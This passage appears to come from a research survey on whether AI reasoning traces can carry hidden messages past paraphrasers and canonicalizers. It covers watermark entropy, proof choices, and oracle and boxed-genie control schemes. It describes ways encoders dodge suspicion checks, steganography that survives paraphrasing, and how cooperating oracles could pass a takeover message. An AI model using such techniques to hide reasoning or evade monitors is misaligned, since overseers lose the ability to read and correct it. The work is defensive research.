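With n = 30 and q = 0.9, this gives 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages out of ten. At q = 0.5 it gives 7.5 bits. For any fixed q between 0 and 1, the capacity grows in proportion to n. With a 1,000-bit message and q = 0.99, about 10 bits would still get through on average, and q would have to exceed 0.998 to bring that below 2.

How much hidden information gets through depends on whether the paraphraser and the decoder miss messages independently. If they always miss the same ones, nothing gets through. More gets through when the decoder is much better than the paraphraser. If the decoder finds every message and the paraphraser catches only half, 15 of the 30 bits arrive on average.

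Roger and Greenblatt address this problem by penalizing answers that look suspicious. GPT-3.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a hidden message, and answers rated above the midpoint of the scale were penalized. This check ruled out the most blatant schemes. But an encoder can run the same check and replace any answer that fails with an ordinary one. One scheme that did this, using invented abbreviations and names, still got an average of 2 bits through context-aware paraphrasing, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality.

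Some successful answers were hard to fault because the question called for arbitrary content. A user who asks for a password wants random-looking characters, and a paraphraser that changed them might break the answer. A story needs a name for its town, and a paraphraser has little reason to replace an unusual one.

### Choices that a weak model can't remake

Roger and Greenblatt divide the failures of paraphrasing into two groups. In one, the paraphraser understands the text but can't produce a good alternative. If a writer illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example may carry information, and a weak model may be unable to build the same explanation around a different one. In a more extreme case, the paraphraser may recognise that a large prime number in a cryptographic program could contain a message but be unable to supply a different prime.

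In the other group, the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to know what it may change. Their example is code with two function calls in a row:

```
update_prices()        send_invoices()
send_invoices()        update_prices()
```

The order matters only if the invoices use the new prices. Otherwise, it is a free choice that can carry one bit. Checking this may require understanding the whole program deeply, so a cautious paraphraser leaves the order alone, which preserves the bit.

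They suggest giving the model fewer of these choices. A developer could penalize answers that use an unusual example where a standard one exists, require primes to come from a common library, and enforce coding rules that leave few optional decisions. They also say code and scientific papers might need reliable standardization, and that it is unclear how well this would work.

This weakness of paraphrasing is a strength of canonical forms. Compare the function calls with two steps from the four-number calculation:

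```
e = a + c              f = b + d
f = b + d              e = a + c
```

Each step lists everything it uses, so a program can detect when two steps don't depend on each other and print them in a fixed order, without any information about what the calculation is for. The formal text that is hardest for a language model to paraphrase may therefore be the easiest to normalize with a program. This works for formats that make each step declare what it depends on, as the records in Chen and colleagues' experiments do. It doesn't work for all code. For example, `update_prices` may change data that `send_invoices` reads, and the two calls don't show that dependency.

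Canonicalizing a formal proof raises a problem similar to the one that examples raise for paraphrasing English. A proof can show that a number with some property exists by naming one, and a canonicalizer that preserves the derivation has to keep that number. The choice of content can therefore carry information in both English explanations and formal proofs, and neither paraphrasing nor canonicalizing removes that information unless it is allowed to change the argument.

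The two methods can also work together. A trace can be mostly English, with calculations or code in separate blocks. A paraphraser can then rewrite the prose while a program normalizes the blocks, provided the paraphraser doesn't change the names and numbers in the blocks.

The choice of content is also the more serious problem for advocates of paraphrasing, because it includes the kinds of reasoning step that carried information through an ordinary paraphrase in Zhou and May's experiments.

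### Paraphrasing and the accuracy of reasoning models

The loss on AlpacaEval was in how much a judge liked an answer. For a reasoning model, the accuracy of the final answer matters more. Experiments from 2026 measured accuracy, and the results depend on what the model has to do with the paraphrased text.

Paraphrasing did little harm when a model only had to derive the final answer from a finished trace. Zhou and May removed the stated answer from each trace and asked the same model to supply it from the remaining reasoning. They tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, on graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems. Accuracy with paraphrased traces stayed within about 1 percent of accuracy with the originals. Without any trace, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and 28 to 43 on the maths problems, so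 the models needed the reasoning. But each model paraphrased its own traces, so this result doesn't show how a weaker paraphraser would affect accuracy.

Continuing to reason from a paraphrased text is harder. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to about 32 billion parameters. They took problems that all the models had solved, cut each reasoning trace off at one of five points, and altered it. The model that had written the trace then continued it eight times. They counted a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

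The models handled almost all of the seven alterations well, including inserted errors and passages from Wikipedia. Paraphrasing the trace up to the cut lowered accuracy most consistently, although success rates generally remained high. This is surprising at first, because the paraphraser, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, was supposed to preserve the meaning, and the researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals to check that it did.

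They attribute the drop to a change of style. About 15 percent of the sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with about 7 percent in the paraphrased passages. The share stayed almost as low when the models continued from those passages. The models adopted the more confident tone and checked themselves less. Seven of the nine also wrote traces 22 to 62 percent shorter than before. The other two wrote much longer ones, but one of them did so after every kind of alteration.

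Adding "Wait" after a paraphrased passage recovered some of the lost accuracy. On logic problems, it raised the success rate by 3 percentage points when the cut came early in the trace and by 0.2 points when it came late. "Wait" also helped after other alterations, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. It does suggest that simply telling the paraphraser to preserve expressions of doubt would help, though a model could use those expressions as a code, which the paraphraser would then let through.

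A third approach is to retrain a model on paraphrased traces so it can adapt to the new style. Anthropic reported such a test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, retraining on original and paraphrased traces produced nearly identical accuracy on maths tasks, with about 86 percent of first attempts correct. If the original wording had contained information the model needed, retraining on paraphrases should have produced lower accuracy.

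Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence similarly in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Rewording can moderately lower performance when a model hasn't trained for it, but the Mythos Preview result suggests that training can make a model robust to rewording.

### Accuracy as a test for hidden information

Paraphrasing can also test whether current models already hide information in their wording, because it should lower the accuracy of a model that relies on a code. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the exact phrasing of traces hardly mattered to models of that time on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt took this as evidence that those models were not using encoded reasoning on those problems.

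*A Concrete Roadmap* proposes applying the same test at deployment. If adding a paraphraser after training doesn't reduce performance, developers can have some confidence that the deployed model isn't relying on encoded reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a score called paraphrasability, which compares the probability of the model's answer after its original trace with the probability after a paraphrase. The score was consistently negative for a model deliberately trained to encode its reasoning, so the test can respond to actual encoded reasoning.

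However, a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing may not mean that hidden information was lost, because a change of style can also lower accuracy. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the doubt that disappeared had been openly expressed, and losing it was enough to hurt performance. Interrupting the reasoning can also hurt performance. In an exploratory trial with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on competition maths by 7 percent.

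A change of style can also help. *Shape of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, used a language model to paraphrase reasoning written by people, which brought it closer to the style of the model being trained, and training on the paraphrased version gave better results. The effect of paraphrasing therefore depends on whether it moves the text toward or away from the trained model's style, and a benefit from a more familiar style could in principle mask the loss of hidden information.

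Stable accuracy is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have preserved the code. Sheffield and colleagues therefore warn that even robustness to strong paraphrasing doesn't rule out steganographic reasoning. Developers also can't use accuracy on maths problems to detect messages unrelated to the maths. To find out whether a paraphraser removes such messages, a developer has to plant some and try to recover them, as Roger and Greenblatt did. Their figures are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a developer who wants to rely on paraphrasing today would need to repeat the test with current models and longer traces.

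## Whether formal text has lower entropy than English

The case for restricted formats assumes that a formal trace leaves a model less free choice than the same reasoning in English. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on watermarks, which, like hidden messages, depend on free choice. Code has lower entropy per token than general prose. But formal text may need more tokens for the same task, so its total entropy could still be higher.

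### Evidence from watermarks

Many watermarks for language models follow a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each step, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. A detector with the key checks whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

This works only where the model gives more than one token a substantial probability. Adding 1 to the green scores multiplies the odds of a green token by about 2.7. If a green and a red token are equally likely, the green token's probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. If the red token has a probability of 99 percent, the green token's probability rises only from 1 to 2.7 percent, and that position gives the detector almost no evidence.

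Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, found that existing watermarks worked badly on programs. They blame the "extremely low entropy" of code, which offers few ways to express the same thing and can break if a single token is wrong. Their method marks only tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold. They tested it on Python problems with StarCoder, an open-weight model for code, and accepted losing about a tenth of the correct programs. On one problem set, their method raised the chance that the detector scored a marked program above a human-written one from 82 to 94 percent.

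*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the average entropy per token of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's output on three tasks. The model continued news articles from C4 (a collection of web text), solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and wrote Python functions for MBPP+. Entropy was lower for the mathematics and the code than for the news articles. Other researchers now assume this ordering. For example, *Signature filtering* (2026) labels C4 "high-entropy" and three sets of code "low-entropy".

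However, the GSM8K solutions are step-by-step explanations in English, so their lower entropy shows that the subject affects entropy, but not that a formal language lowers it. The comparison between code and prose doesn't isolate the effect of language either, because a programming problem specifies what the function must do, while a news article can continue in many directions. An English description of the same function might also be quite predictable.

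English can be very predictable in places, such as the rest of a well-known proverb once a writer has begun it, which is nearly as predictable as the opening line of a for-loop. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) examined three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as they answered financial questions and wrote code. At about 90 percent of positions, the most likely token had a probability of at least one half.

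### Proof languages

There appears to be no published measurement of token entropy in proofs written by a current prover, in Lean or any other proof language. Python's token entropy is only a rough guide to Lean's, because Lean's checker rejects much more than Python does and provers train on different text.

*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) comes closest. It rewrites a theorem statement in several equivalent ways and uses a prover's token probabilities to pick the seven most natural versions, so the necessary probabilities are available for some provers. But the paper scores the statement the prover receives, while the entropy of a proof depends on what the prover might write next.

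In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) measure the entropy of programs in SMT-LIB, a standard language for giving logical problems to automatic solvers. Their method could be adapted to proofs. After a language model writes several programs for the same task, they parse the programs and count how often each grammar rule is used. From these counts they estimate the probability of each option the grammar offers, and then the entropy of each type of choice. Their measure, grammar entropy, is the average of these entropies, weighted by how often each type of choice arises. A value of 1 bit means that, on average, the model's choice of rule is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

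The method separates structural choices from differences in tokenization, but its estimates are approximate. It treats choices in different parts of a program as independent, which tends to overstate the total entropy, while a small sample tends to understate it. Some of the measured entropy also comes from mistakes. On logic tasks, grammar entropy predicted wrong answers well, so high values partly reflected a model's uncertainty about how to translate the problem. A model that had mastered the format would have less of this entropy.

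### How the unit changes the answer

The choice of unit matters even within English. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on their two sets of questions. The last column is the ratio of their averages.

| Questions | Entropy per answer | Length in characters | Entropy per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 783 bits | 1,274 | 0.61 bits |
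| Mathematics (AQUA-RAT) | 521 bits | 807 | 0.65 bits |

A mathematics answer has a third less entropy than an open-ended one, but only because it is shorter. Mathematics answers have slightly more entropy per character, although the difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the figures.

This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, who counted per token. Mathematical text contains many digits and symbols, which often form short tokens. Suppose both kinds of text have 0.6 bits per character, and tokens average four characters in prose and three in mathematics. The prose would then have 2.4 bits per token and the mathematics 1.8. The two teams also used different models and questions.

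Length matters even more when comparing English with a formal language. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal counterpart is called the de Bruijn factor. It is usually above 1 because a formal proof has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. It varies with the subject, the language and the available library of proved results, and automation can lower it by filling in routine steps.

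Length also depends on who writes the proof. *TheoremBench* (2026) compares Lean proofs by language models with human proofs of the same theorems, also in Lean. Successful proofs by two of the models, from the DeepSeek and Goedel families, were mostly much longer than the human ones, while those by a third, Kimina, were closer in length. A de Bruijn factor measured on human proofs could therefore underestimate how much text a model produces.

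An invented example shows how length can reverse the result. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens of English at 0.6 bits per token, or in 4,000 tokens of a formal language at 0.2 bits per token:

English: 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 bits
Formal: 0.2 × 4,000 = 800 bits

The formal trace has a third of the English trace's entropy per token but a third more entropy in total. At these rates, its total would be lower only if it took fewer than 3,000 tokens.

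The right unit depends on the risk. If software rewrites the trace at regular intervals, the entropy of each stretch between rewrites limits what can pass from one stretch to the next. If a finished trace goes to another reader, the limit is the entropy of the whole trace. Bits per solved problem is the most useful unit for choosing a format, because a developer needs the problem solved and has to accept whatever length that takes.

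### Temperature and tuning

Entropy also depends on how the software samples tokens. It usually divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the choice between them has 0.72 bits of entropy. This falls to 0.32 bits at temperature 0.5 and about 0.01 bits at 0.2.

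Lee and colleagues show the effect on code with a watermark designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged. When StarCoder ran at temperature 0.2, the detector did no better than chance on one set of Python problems. At temperature 1, with no cutoff for unlikely tokens, the detector scored a marked program above a human-written one 73 percent of the time. These settings left more room for the watermark, but the share of correct programs, measured without it, fell from 33 to 18 percent.

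Lowering the temperature reduces entropy in English too, so a comparison of formats has to use the same temperature for both and the probabilities that the software samples from. Park and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their entropies measure how the model spread probability across possible tokens rather than variation in its output. A low temperature gives little protection against a code the model learned in training, since the coded token may be the most likely one.

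Tuning a model to follow instructions can reduce entropy further. For a tuned version of StarCoder, Lee and colleagues had to search for entropy thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for the original. On the tuned model, the watermark that depended on unchanged probabilities did no better than chance, even at temperature 1. The difference between GPT-2 and newer models in Pang and Bai's tests suggests that English has probably become more predictable too, so the gap between formats may change between model generations. None of these per-token entropy measurements comes from a current frontier model or from one trained to write long reasoning traces.

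### A few positions with many options

A formal trace can have low average entropy per token and still contain a few very free choices. In the invented example, the formal trace's 800 bits could all come from 80 names, each carrying 10 bits because it is drawn evenly from 1,024 possibilities, while the other 3,920 tokens are forced. A canonicalizer that assigns standard names would then remove all 800 bits. But if the 800 bits came from choices between derivations instead, the average would be the same and standard names would remove none of them.

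When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in marked programs, their detector's success rate dropped to about 80 percent. They attribute the drop to variable names making up a large share of the high-entropy tokens in code. This is encouraging for advocates of canonical forms, because names are among the easiest choices to remove.

Average entropy is even less informative for mixed text. *CATMark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies outputs that combine predictable code with freer comments, or formulas with explanations. It argues that no single entropy threshold suits both parts, and its method sets a separate threshold for each kind of context. A formal trace with a free-text field also needs its parts treated separately. If 900 tokens of strict syntax have almost no entropy and a 100-token comment has 1 bit per token, the average is only about 0.1 bits per token, yet the comment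 has as much room for hidden information as any other English text of the same length.

A hidden mark can also survive editing in low-entropy text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies watermarks that no efficient test can detect without the key. Earlier schemes of this kind that could survive widespread editing needed many tokens whose entropy grew with vocabulary size. The new scheme needs only a fixed fraction of tokens to have about 1 bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, its mark survives random replacement of almost half the tokens. This guarantee holds for sufficiently long texts. The mark only identifies the model that wrote the text, so the result doesn't give a rate for longer messages.

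Hidden information may even be harder to remove from predictable text, because a paraphraser has fewer acceptable alternatives. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase marked solutions to the GSM8K problems. The average detection score fell from 14.9 to 10.0, but human-written solutions averaged only 0.1, so the detector still separated the paraphrased solutions from the human-written ones almost perfectly. Park and colleagues suggest that the paraphraser kept many of the original tokens because it had to keep the mathematics correct. The entropy of a trace before rewriting therefore poorly predicts how much hidden information remains afterwards.

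### A direct comparison

To settle the question, researchers would need to have one model solve the same problems in formal text and in English, and measure the bits per solved problem before and after rewriting. No published experiment appears to have done this, but most of the methods exist.

*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) shows how to estimate the entropy of a whole response. Like Roger and Greenblatt, it adds up the next-token entropies along an answer, but it averages the totals over n answers to the same prompt x:

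Ĥ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ H(token i | x and the earlier tokens of answer j).

That paper used four answers per prompt and 100 tokens per answer. Reasoning traces can be much longer, so the experiment would have to cover each full trace. For the restricted format, it would have to compute the entropies after applying the mask.

The model should be trained on both formats before its entropy is measured, because applying a mask to a model that hasn't been trained on them can raise entropy. The training traces should also come from a source that has no reason to contain a hidden code, because a learned code can lower the measured entropy.

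A comparison of formats should count the bits used in failed attempts. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model tries 100 problems in each format. In English it uses 600 bits per attempt and solves 90 problems, which is 667 bits per solved problem. In the formal language it uses 500 bits per attempt but solves only 60, which is 833 bits per solved problem. Researchers should also report the totals for problems solved in both formats, because a format that fails on hard problems will otherwise seem to produce short traces. *TheoremBench* similarly warns against comparing the lengths of successful proofs without considering how many theorems each prover solved.

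Comparing English with formal text after rewriting requires the same measure for both. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate of 3 bits per kilobyte, 1,000 tokens of English (roughly 4 kilobytes) would carry about 12 bits through a paraphraser. This figure can't be compared with the entropy left in a canonical formal trace, because it is what particular hiding schemes achieved, while the remaining entropy is an upper limit for all schemes that preserve the normal statistics.

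A fair comparison would apply Roger and Greenblatt's planted-message test to both kinds of trace, using a paraphraser for the English and a canonicalizer for the formal traces. It would also put equal effort into designing hiding schemes for each. For short typed steps, researchers could also calculate the maximum information that could still be hidden after canonicalization by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to write the same step. They can't do this for English, because nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence.

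## Whether the choice among valid derivation steps can be removed

A canonicalizer can standardize the names, layout and order of a formal trace, but the model still chooses which argument to use. For example, a model could prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n by treating even and odd n separately. It could also use induction, proving the claim for n = 0 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Or it could cite the lemma that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, which must therefore be a whole number. A checker accepts all three proofs, and standardizing their surface form does not turn one into another. If the model and a reader shared a code, the model could use its choice of proof to send one of three messages.

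Longer proofs involve such choices at many points. The writer decides which lemmas to use, which cases to distinguish, and whether to work forward from the premises or backward from the goal. When a theorem claims that something exists, the writer may also choose which example, or witness, to name. Zhou and May's codes relied on similar choices in English. They hid information in the kind of reasoning step used, and it survived a paraphraser.

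### The size of a derivation choice

Suppose a canonicalizer has already merged all surface variants and removed unused steps. Let s be the trace so far, and let G be the event that the model reaches the goal within a length limit. The size of the choice at s is the entropy of the next step among traces that succeed:

h(s) = −Σ P(v | s, G) log₂ P(v | s, G),

where v runs over the valid next steps from which the model can still reach the goal. By the chain rule, the average values of h(s) for all the steps add up to the entropy of the whole derivation. If a model picks each of the three routes for n(n + 1) equally often, that choice has 1.58 bits. If it splits into cases 90 percent of the time and takes each of the other routes 5 percent of the time, the choice has 0.57 bits.

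Without the length limit and the removal of unused steps, the definition would exclude very little, because a correct but pointless step rarely prevents a proof from reaching its goal later.

In the calculation that adds four numbers, 15 derivations remained after all the surface choices were gone. If they are equally likely, they have 3.9 bits of entropy, of which the first step accounts for 2.56 and the second for 1.35. The third step has no alternatives. A rule that the model must add from left to right leaves only one derivation and zero bits:

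```
e = a + b
f = e + c
g = f + d
```

Even this rule can make the arithmetic harder. The easy way to add 97, 46, 3 and 54 is to pair 97 with 3 and 46 with 54, which gives 100 twice. The rule instead requires the intermediate results 143 and 146, which gives an error-prone model more chances to make a mistake.

### Why proofs have no left-to-right rule

The rule works for sums because every grouping gives the right total, so applying it doesn't require looking ahead. In a proof, most valid steps don't help. A rule that always took the alphabetically first valid step could produce an endless list of true but irrelevant statements. A better rule would take the first step from which a proof of at most 1,000 lines is still possible. But to apply it, a program has to find out whether such a proof exists, which is about as hard as proving the theorem. Without the length limit, no program can decide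 this in general, as Church and Turing proved in 1936 for first-order logic.

Fixed rules can still settle some choices. For example, a developer could require the smallest witness, so that a proof that some prime is larger than 100 has to name 101. But the smallest witness can be much harder to find than any other. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. R. Sherman Lehman found a counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960. Minoru Tanaka established only in 1980 that the smallest is 906,150,257, so a format that required the smallest witness would have rejected a valid disproof for 20 years.

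Some tasks, such as long multiplication by a prescribed method, have exactly one correct trace. But an ordinary program can carry out a prescribed method, so there is little reason to give such tasks to a language model.

### Signatures in valid solutions

Research on chip design shows that people can deliberately put messages into valid solutions. One standard problem in that field is graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network a colour so that connected points differ, using as few colours as possible. Compilers solve the same problem when they assign a program's variables to a processor's registers.

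A company that has found a good solution to a problem may want to sign it. A signature can be hidden in an image as tiny errors, but a graph colouring with an error is useless, so Qu and Potkonjak's *Hiding Signatures in Graph Coloring Solutions* (1999) uses the signature to choose extra constraints, which are added before the problem is solved. The paper analyses three ways to do this: connecting extra pairs of points, fixing the colours of selected points in advance, and adding new points and connections. The result is still a correct colouring of the original graph, but it also satisfies constraints that an unsigned colouring would probably violate.

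Suppose a colouring uses ten colours about equally often. Two unconnected points chosen at random then have different colours about 90 percent of the time. With 100 extra connections, an unsigned colouring would satisfy all of them by chance about once in 38,000 cases.

The extra constraints may force the solver to use more colours. Four points in a row need only two colours, which can be arranged in only one way if the names of the colours are ignored. Allowing a third colour, one more than necessary, gives four ways, or 2 bits. A stronger signature doesn't necessarily need more extra colours. Qu and Potkonjak (1998), in *Analysis of watermarking techniques for graph coloring problem*, prove that for large random networks, two of their methods can make a chance match as unlikely as desired with at most one extra colour.

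Information can often be hidden in the choice among valid solutions without any loss of quality. *Fingerprinting Intellectual Property Using Constraint-Addition* (Qu and Potkonjak, 2000) describes a way to give each customer a different but functionally identical version of a design, so that the owner can trace illegal copies. On networks from real compilers, the method produced millions of different colourings, all with the minimum number of colours. The choice among a million solutions carries about 20 bits. On random networks, it was harder to find many solutions without losing quality.

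The same approach works for satisfiability problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. The formula "x or y" has three solutions, so a choice among them can carry 1.58 bits, and adding a condition such as "not x" leaves only one. In *Watermarking Graph Partitioning Solutions*, Wolfe, Wong and Potkonjak sign solutions to the problem of dividing a network into parts, without changing the software that finds those solutions.

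*Cryptanalysis of UCLA Watermarking Schemes for Intellectual Property Protection* (Van Le and Desmedt, 2003) examines the security of such schemes. They could fail as proof of ownership, which has to convince a third party who may doubt it, and still show that a correct solution can carry information to a reader who knows the code. A formal proof is similar to a colouring in this respect, because a program can confirm that it is valid without finding out why its author chose it over other valid proofs.

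### Christiano's search for the first proof

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2010) considers how to get a useful proof from an AI system that nobody trusts. He imagines the system as a hostile genie in a bottle, far more intelligent than any human. A filter processes everything the genie writes before anyone sees it. Christiano rejects the obvious design, a filter that lets through any valid proof and blocks everything else, because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, could also encode a threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence.

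In a comment on the post, jimrandomh describes the goal as removing all "degrees of freedom besides correctness". Christiano's filter therefore reports only one bit, whether the genie has supplied a valid proof that meets a stated condition. It always reports after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, so that the genie can't send information through timing.

Each question goes to a new genie. If the filter reports yes, the owner releases the genie into another world, where it can't affect people; otherwise, the owner destroys it. Christiano assumes that each genie cares more about being released than about harming humanity. A genie can't get a yes without a valid proof, so it can only deceive the owner by withholding a proof it has found, which gets it destroyed.

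The questions first find the length of the shortest proof and then its content, one binary digit at a time. Suppose the genies can find only two proofs, 0110 and 1011:

| Can you find a proof that … | Report |
|---|---|
| has length 1? Length 2? Length 3? | No, each time |
| has length 4? | Yes |
| has length 4 and begins with 0? | Yes |
| begins with 00? | No |
| begins with 01? | Yes |
| begins with 010? | No |
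| begins with 011? | Yes |
| is 0110? | Yes |

The result is the shortest proof the genies can find or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically. If every genie hands over a proof whenever it can, none of them influences which proof comes out. But the method doesn't make the proof itself harmless. Christiano notes that if almost all solutions to a problem are dangerous, this one probably is too.

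This procedure takes about two questions per digit. Christiano also sketches a faster version that could extract a proof of a trillion digits in about 80 questions. A binary search first finds the proof's length in about 40 questions. The filter then adds random conditions, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, so k conditions reduce N valid proofs to about N/2ᵏ. Another binary search of about 40 questions finds how many conditions leave just one proof. The last genie hands over that entire proof, the only one it knows that can pass. This version yields a random valid proof instead of the alphabetically first one.

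### Why the scheme fails

Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it. The scheme has no way to verify a report of no. Suppose the genies want the owner to read 1011 because it contains a harmful message. The genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 withholds 0110, and the filter reports no. Even if all the later genies cooperate with the owner, the search still ends at 1011. Each report contains only one bit, but together the reports spell out a whole proof, so they can carry as much hidden information as the proof itself. The scheme's safety therefore depends entirely on the genies' incentives.

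Christiano first argued that no genie would sacrifice itself, since nothing the others did afterwards could make up for its destruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that genies in similar situations could predict one another's choices and cooperate without communicating. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, pointed out that they could also choose the same message without discussing it, by all aiming for the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message.

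About two years later, Wei Dai asked whether the genies might commit to cooperating before they knew whether they could find a proof. The comment refers to Dai's earlier puzzle, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In it, two AI systems want different things, and a mathematical fact that neither has worked out yet determines which of them wins. The winner can produce 10¹⁰ units of what it wants, or give up control so that the loser gets 10²⁰ units of what the loser wants. A system that knows it has won has no reason to give up control. But if both commit, before either knows the result, to the winner giving up control, each does better because it has an even chance of 10²⁰ units instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

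A genie that hasn't started searching is in a similar position, because it may fail to find a proof and be destroyed anyway. Suppose 100 genies receive questions and 50 will find nothing. If five of the others withhold their proofs, the search ends at a message that leads to a takeover, and the new ruler compensates all 100. Before searching, every genie would prefer this plan. Compensation is possible if, for example, the genies want as many paperclips as possible, because someone else can make paperclips after a genie is gone.

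Christiano's answer had been to use genies with goals that no later event can satisfy, such as having a reward button pressed before a punishment button. The comment by cousin_it shows that this isn't enough, because an AI system that considers many possible worlds outside its box may act strangely, including by conspiring with other systems. In an earlier edit to the post, Christiano gives the example of a system that wants its reward button pressed but might refrain from pressing it, because it suspects that it is a simulation and that the real button gets pressed only if the simulated system refrains. Similarly, a genie that cares only about its own reward might withhold a proof.

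According to the same edit, relying on the scheme would first require a way to prove statements of the form "a rational agent will do X". Commenters on Dai's puzzle disagreed about what a rational agent should do. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which builds partly on Christiano's ideas, describes a solution to a variant of the puzzle, but only as one that "seems to work".

Copies of a language model could coordinate without any such reasoning. If the model had learned in training to withhold certain proofs, every copy that received a question would withhold them.

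### Verifying that no shorter proof exists

The scheme wouldn't need incentives if the genie had to prove every "no". A proof is compact evidence for a "yes", but there is no known general way to give equally compact evidence that no proof exists. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested asking the genie for its solution together with a proof that the solution is the shortest. Christiano replied that a hundred smart people could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but probably couldn't prove that they had found the shortest proof.

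In principle, a program can check every shorter text. Another commenter put the practical limit at about 2⁷⁰ candidates. There are 2⁷² possible texts of nine eight-bit characters, which exceeds that limit. Generating only well-formed proofs reduces the number of candidates, but that number still grows exponentially with length. A shortest proof may also be hard for people to follow, because it omits everything the checker doesn't need.

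Exhaustive search is practical for very small steps. In the blue cat example, a program can try every combination of the available facts and find `h2 cat h1` almost immediately. A developer could therefore have a program prove each small step and let the model choose only the intermediate statements. This removes the model's choices within each step, but its choice of statements can still carry information.

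### Unique answers and short answers

A gatekeeper program can avoid these difficulties by accepting only problems that provably have at most one answer. For example, the only way to write 8,051 as a product of primes, ignoring order, is 83 × 97. The gatekeeper checks the proof of uniqueness, passes the problem to the untrusted system, verifies the system's answer and releases it at a fixed time. The system can give only the right answer or none, so it can hide at most one bit per problem, whatever its incentives.

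However, few useful problems come with such a proof. People want general AI systems mostly for problems that are ambiguous or have many acceptable solutions. A theorem usually has many proofs, since adding an intermediate lemma produces another. Even when the answer is unique, the reasoning behind it usually isn't, so the gatekeeper could release the answer but not the trace.

A looser restriction lets the system choose from a short list of answers. With 32 answers on the list, each reply can carry at most 5 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a low-bandwidth oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Its developers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

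Longer answers bring back the problem with Christiano's scheme. Suppose the developers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but two harmless halves can combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if, before the second oracle starts, the developers can confirm the first half is correct, reward the first oracle, and shut it down. If a single oracle answers several questions, it must optimize only for the reward for its current answer.

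In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong later acknowledged that oracles able to cooperate as Yudkowsky described could get around the limit. Their many small answers could add up to the design of a harmful AI, which would then give each oracle the maximum reward. If the oracles answer in turn and see the earlier answers, they don't need this ability, because each can add the next piece.

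A reasoning trace is like a series of oracles that answer in turn. In the strict format with 720 possible steps, each step carries at most 9.5 bits, but the model reads its earlier steps, so it can spread a message of up to 190 bits over 20 steps. Running a proof checker after every step doesn't satisfy Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition, because the checker confirms that the step is valid but not that it was the only right one.

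### Rebuilding a proof from hints

A developer can also discard the untrusted model's proof and keep only a few hints from it. A weaker prover that the developer trusts then finds its own proof with the help of the hints, which might name a lemma, a witness or the variable to use for induction. If the prover always produces the same proof from the same theorem and hints, then for a given theorem

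I(M; P) ≤ H(K) ≤ log₂ N,

where M is the hidden message, P the rebuilt proof, K the hints and N the number of different sets of hints that the format allows. As with canonical forms, this limit holds for any code. It also doesn't depend on the length of the proof.

If the hints can name lemmas from a library of 65,536, naming one lemma takes 16 bits. Naming five in alphabetical order takes about 73 bits rather than 80, because their order carries no information. If the prover fails and the developer asks for more hints, the limit has to include the hints from every round.

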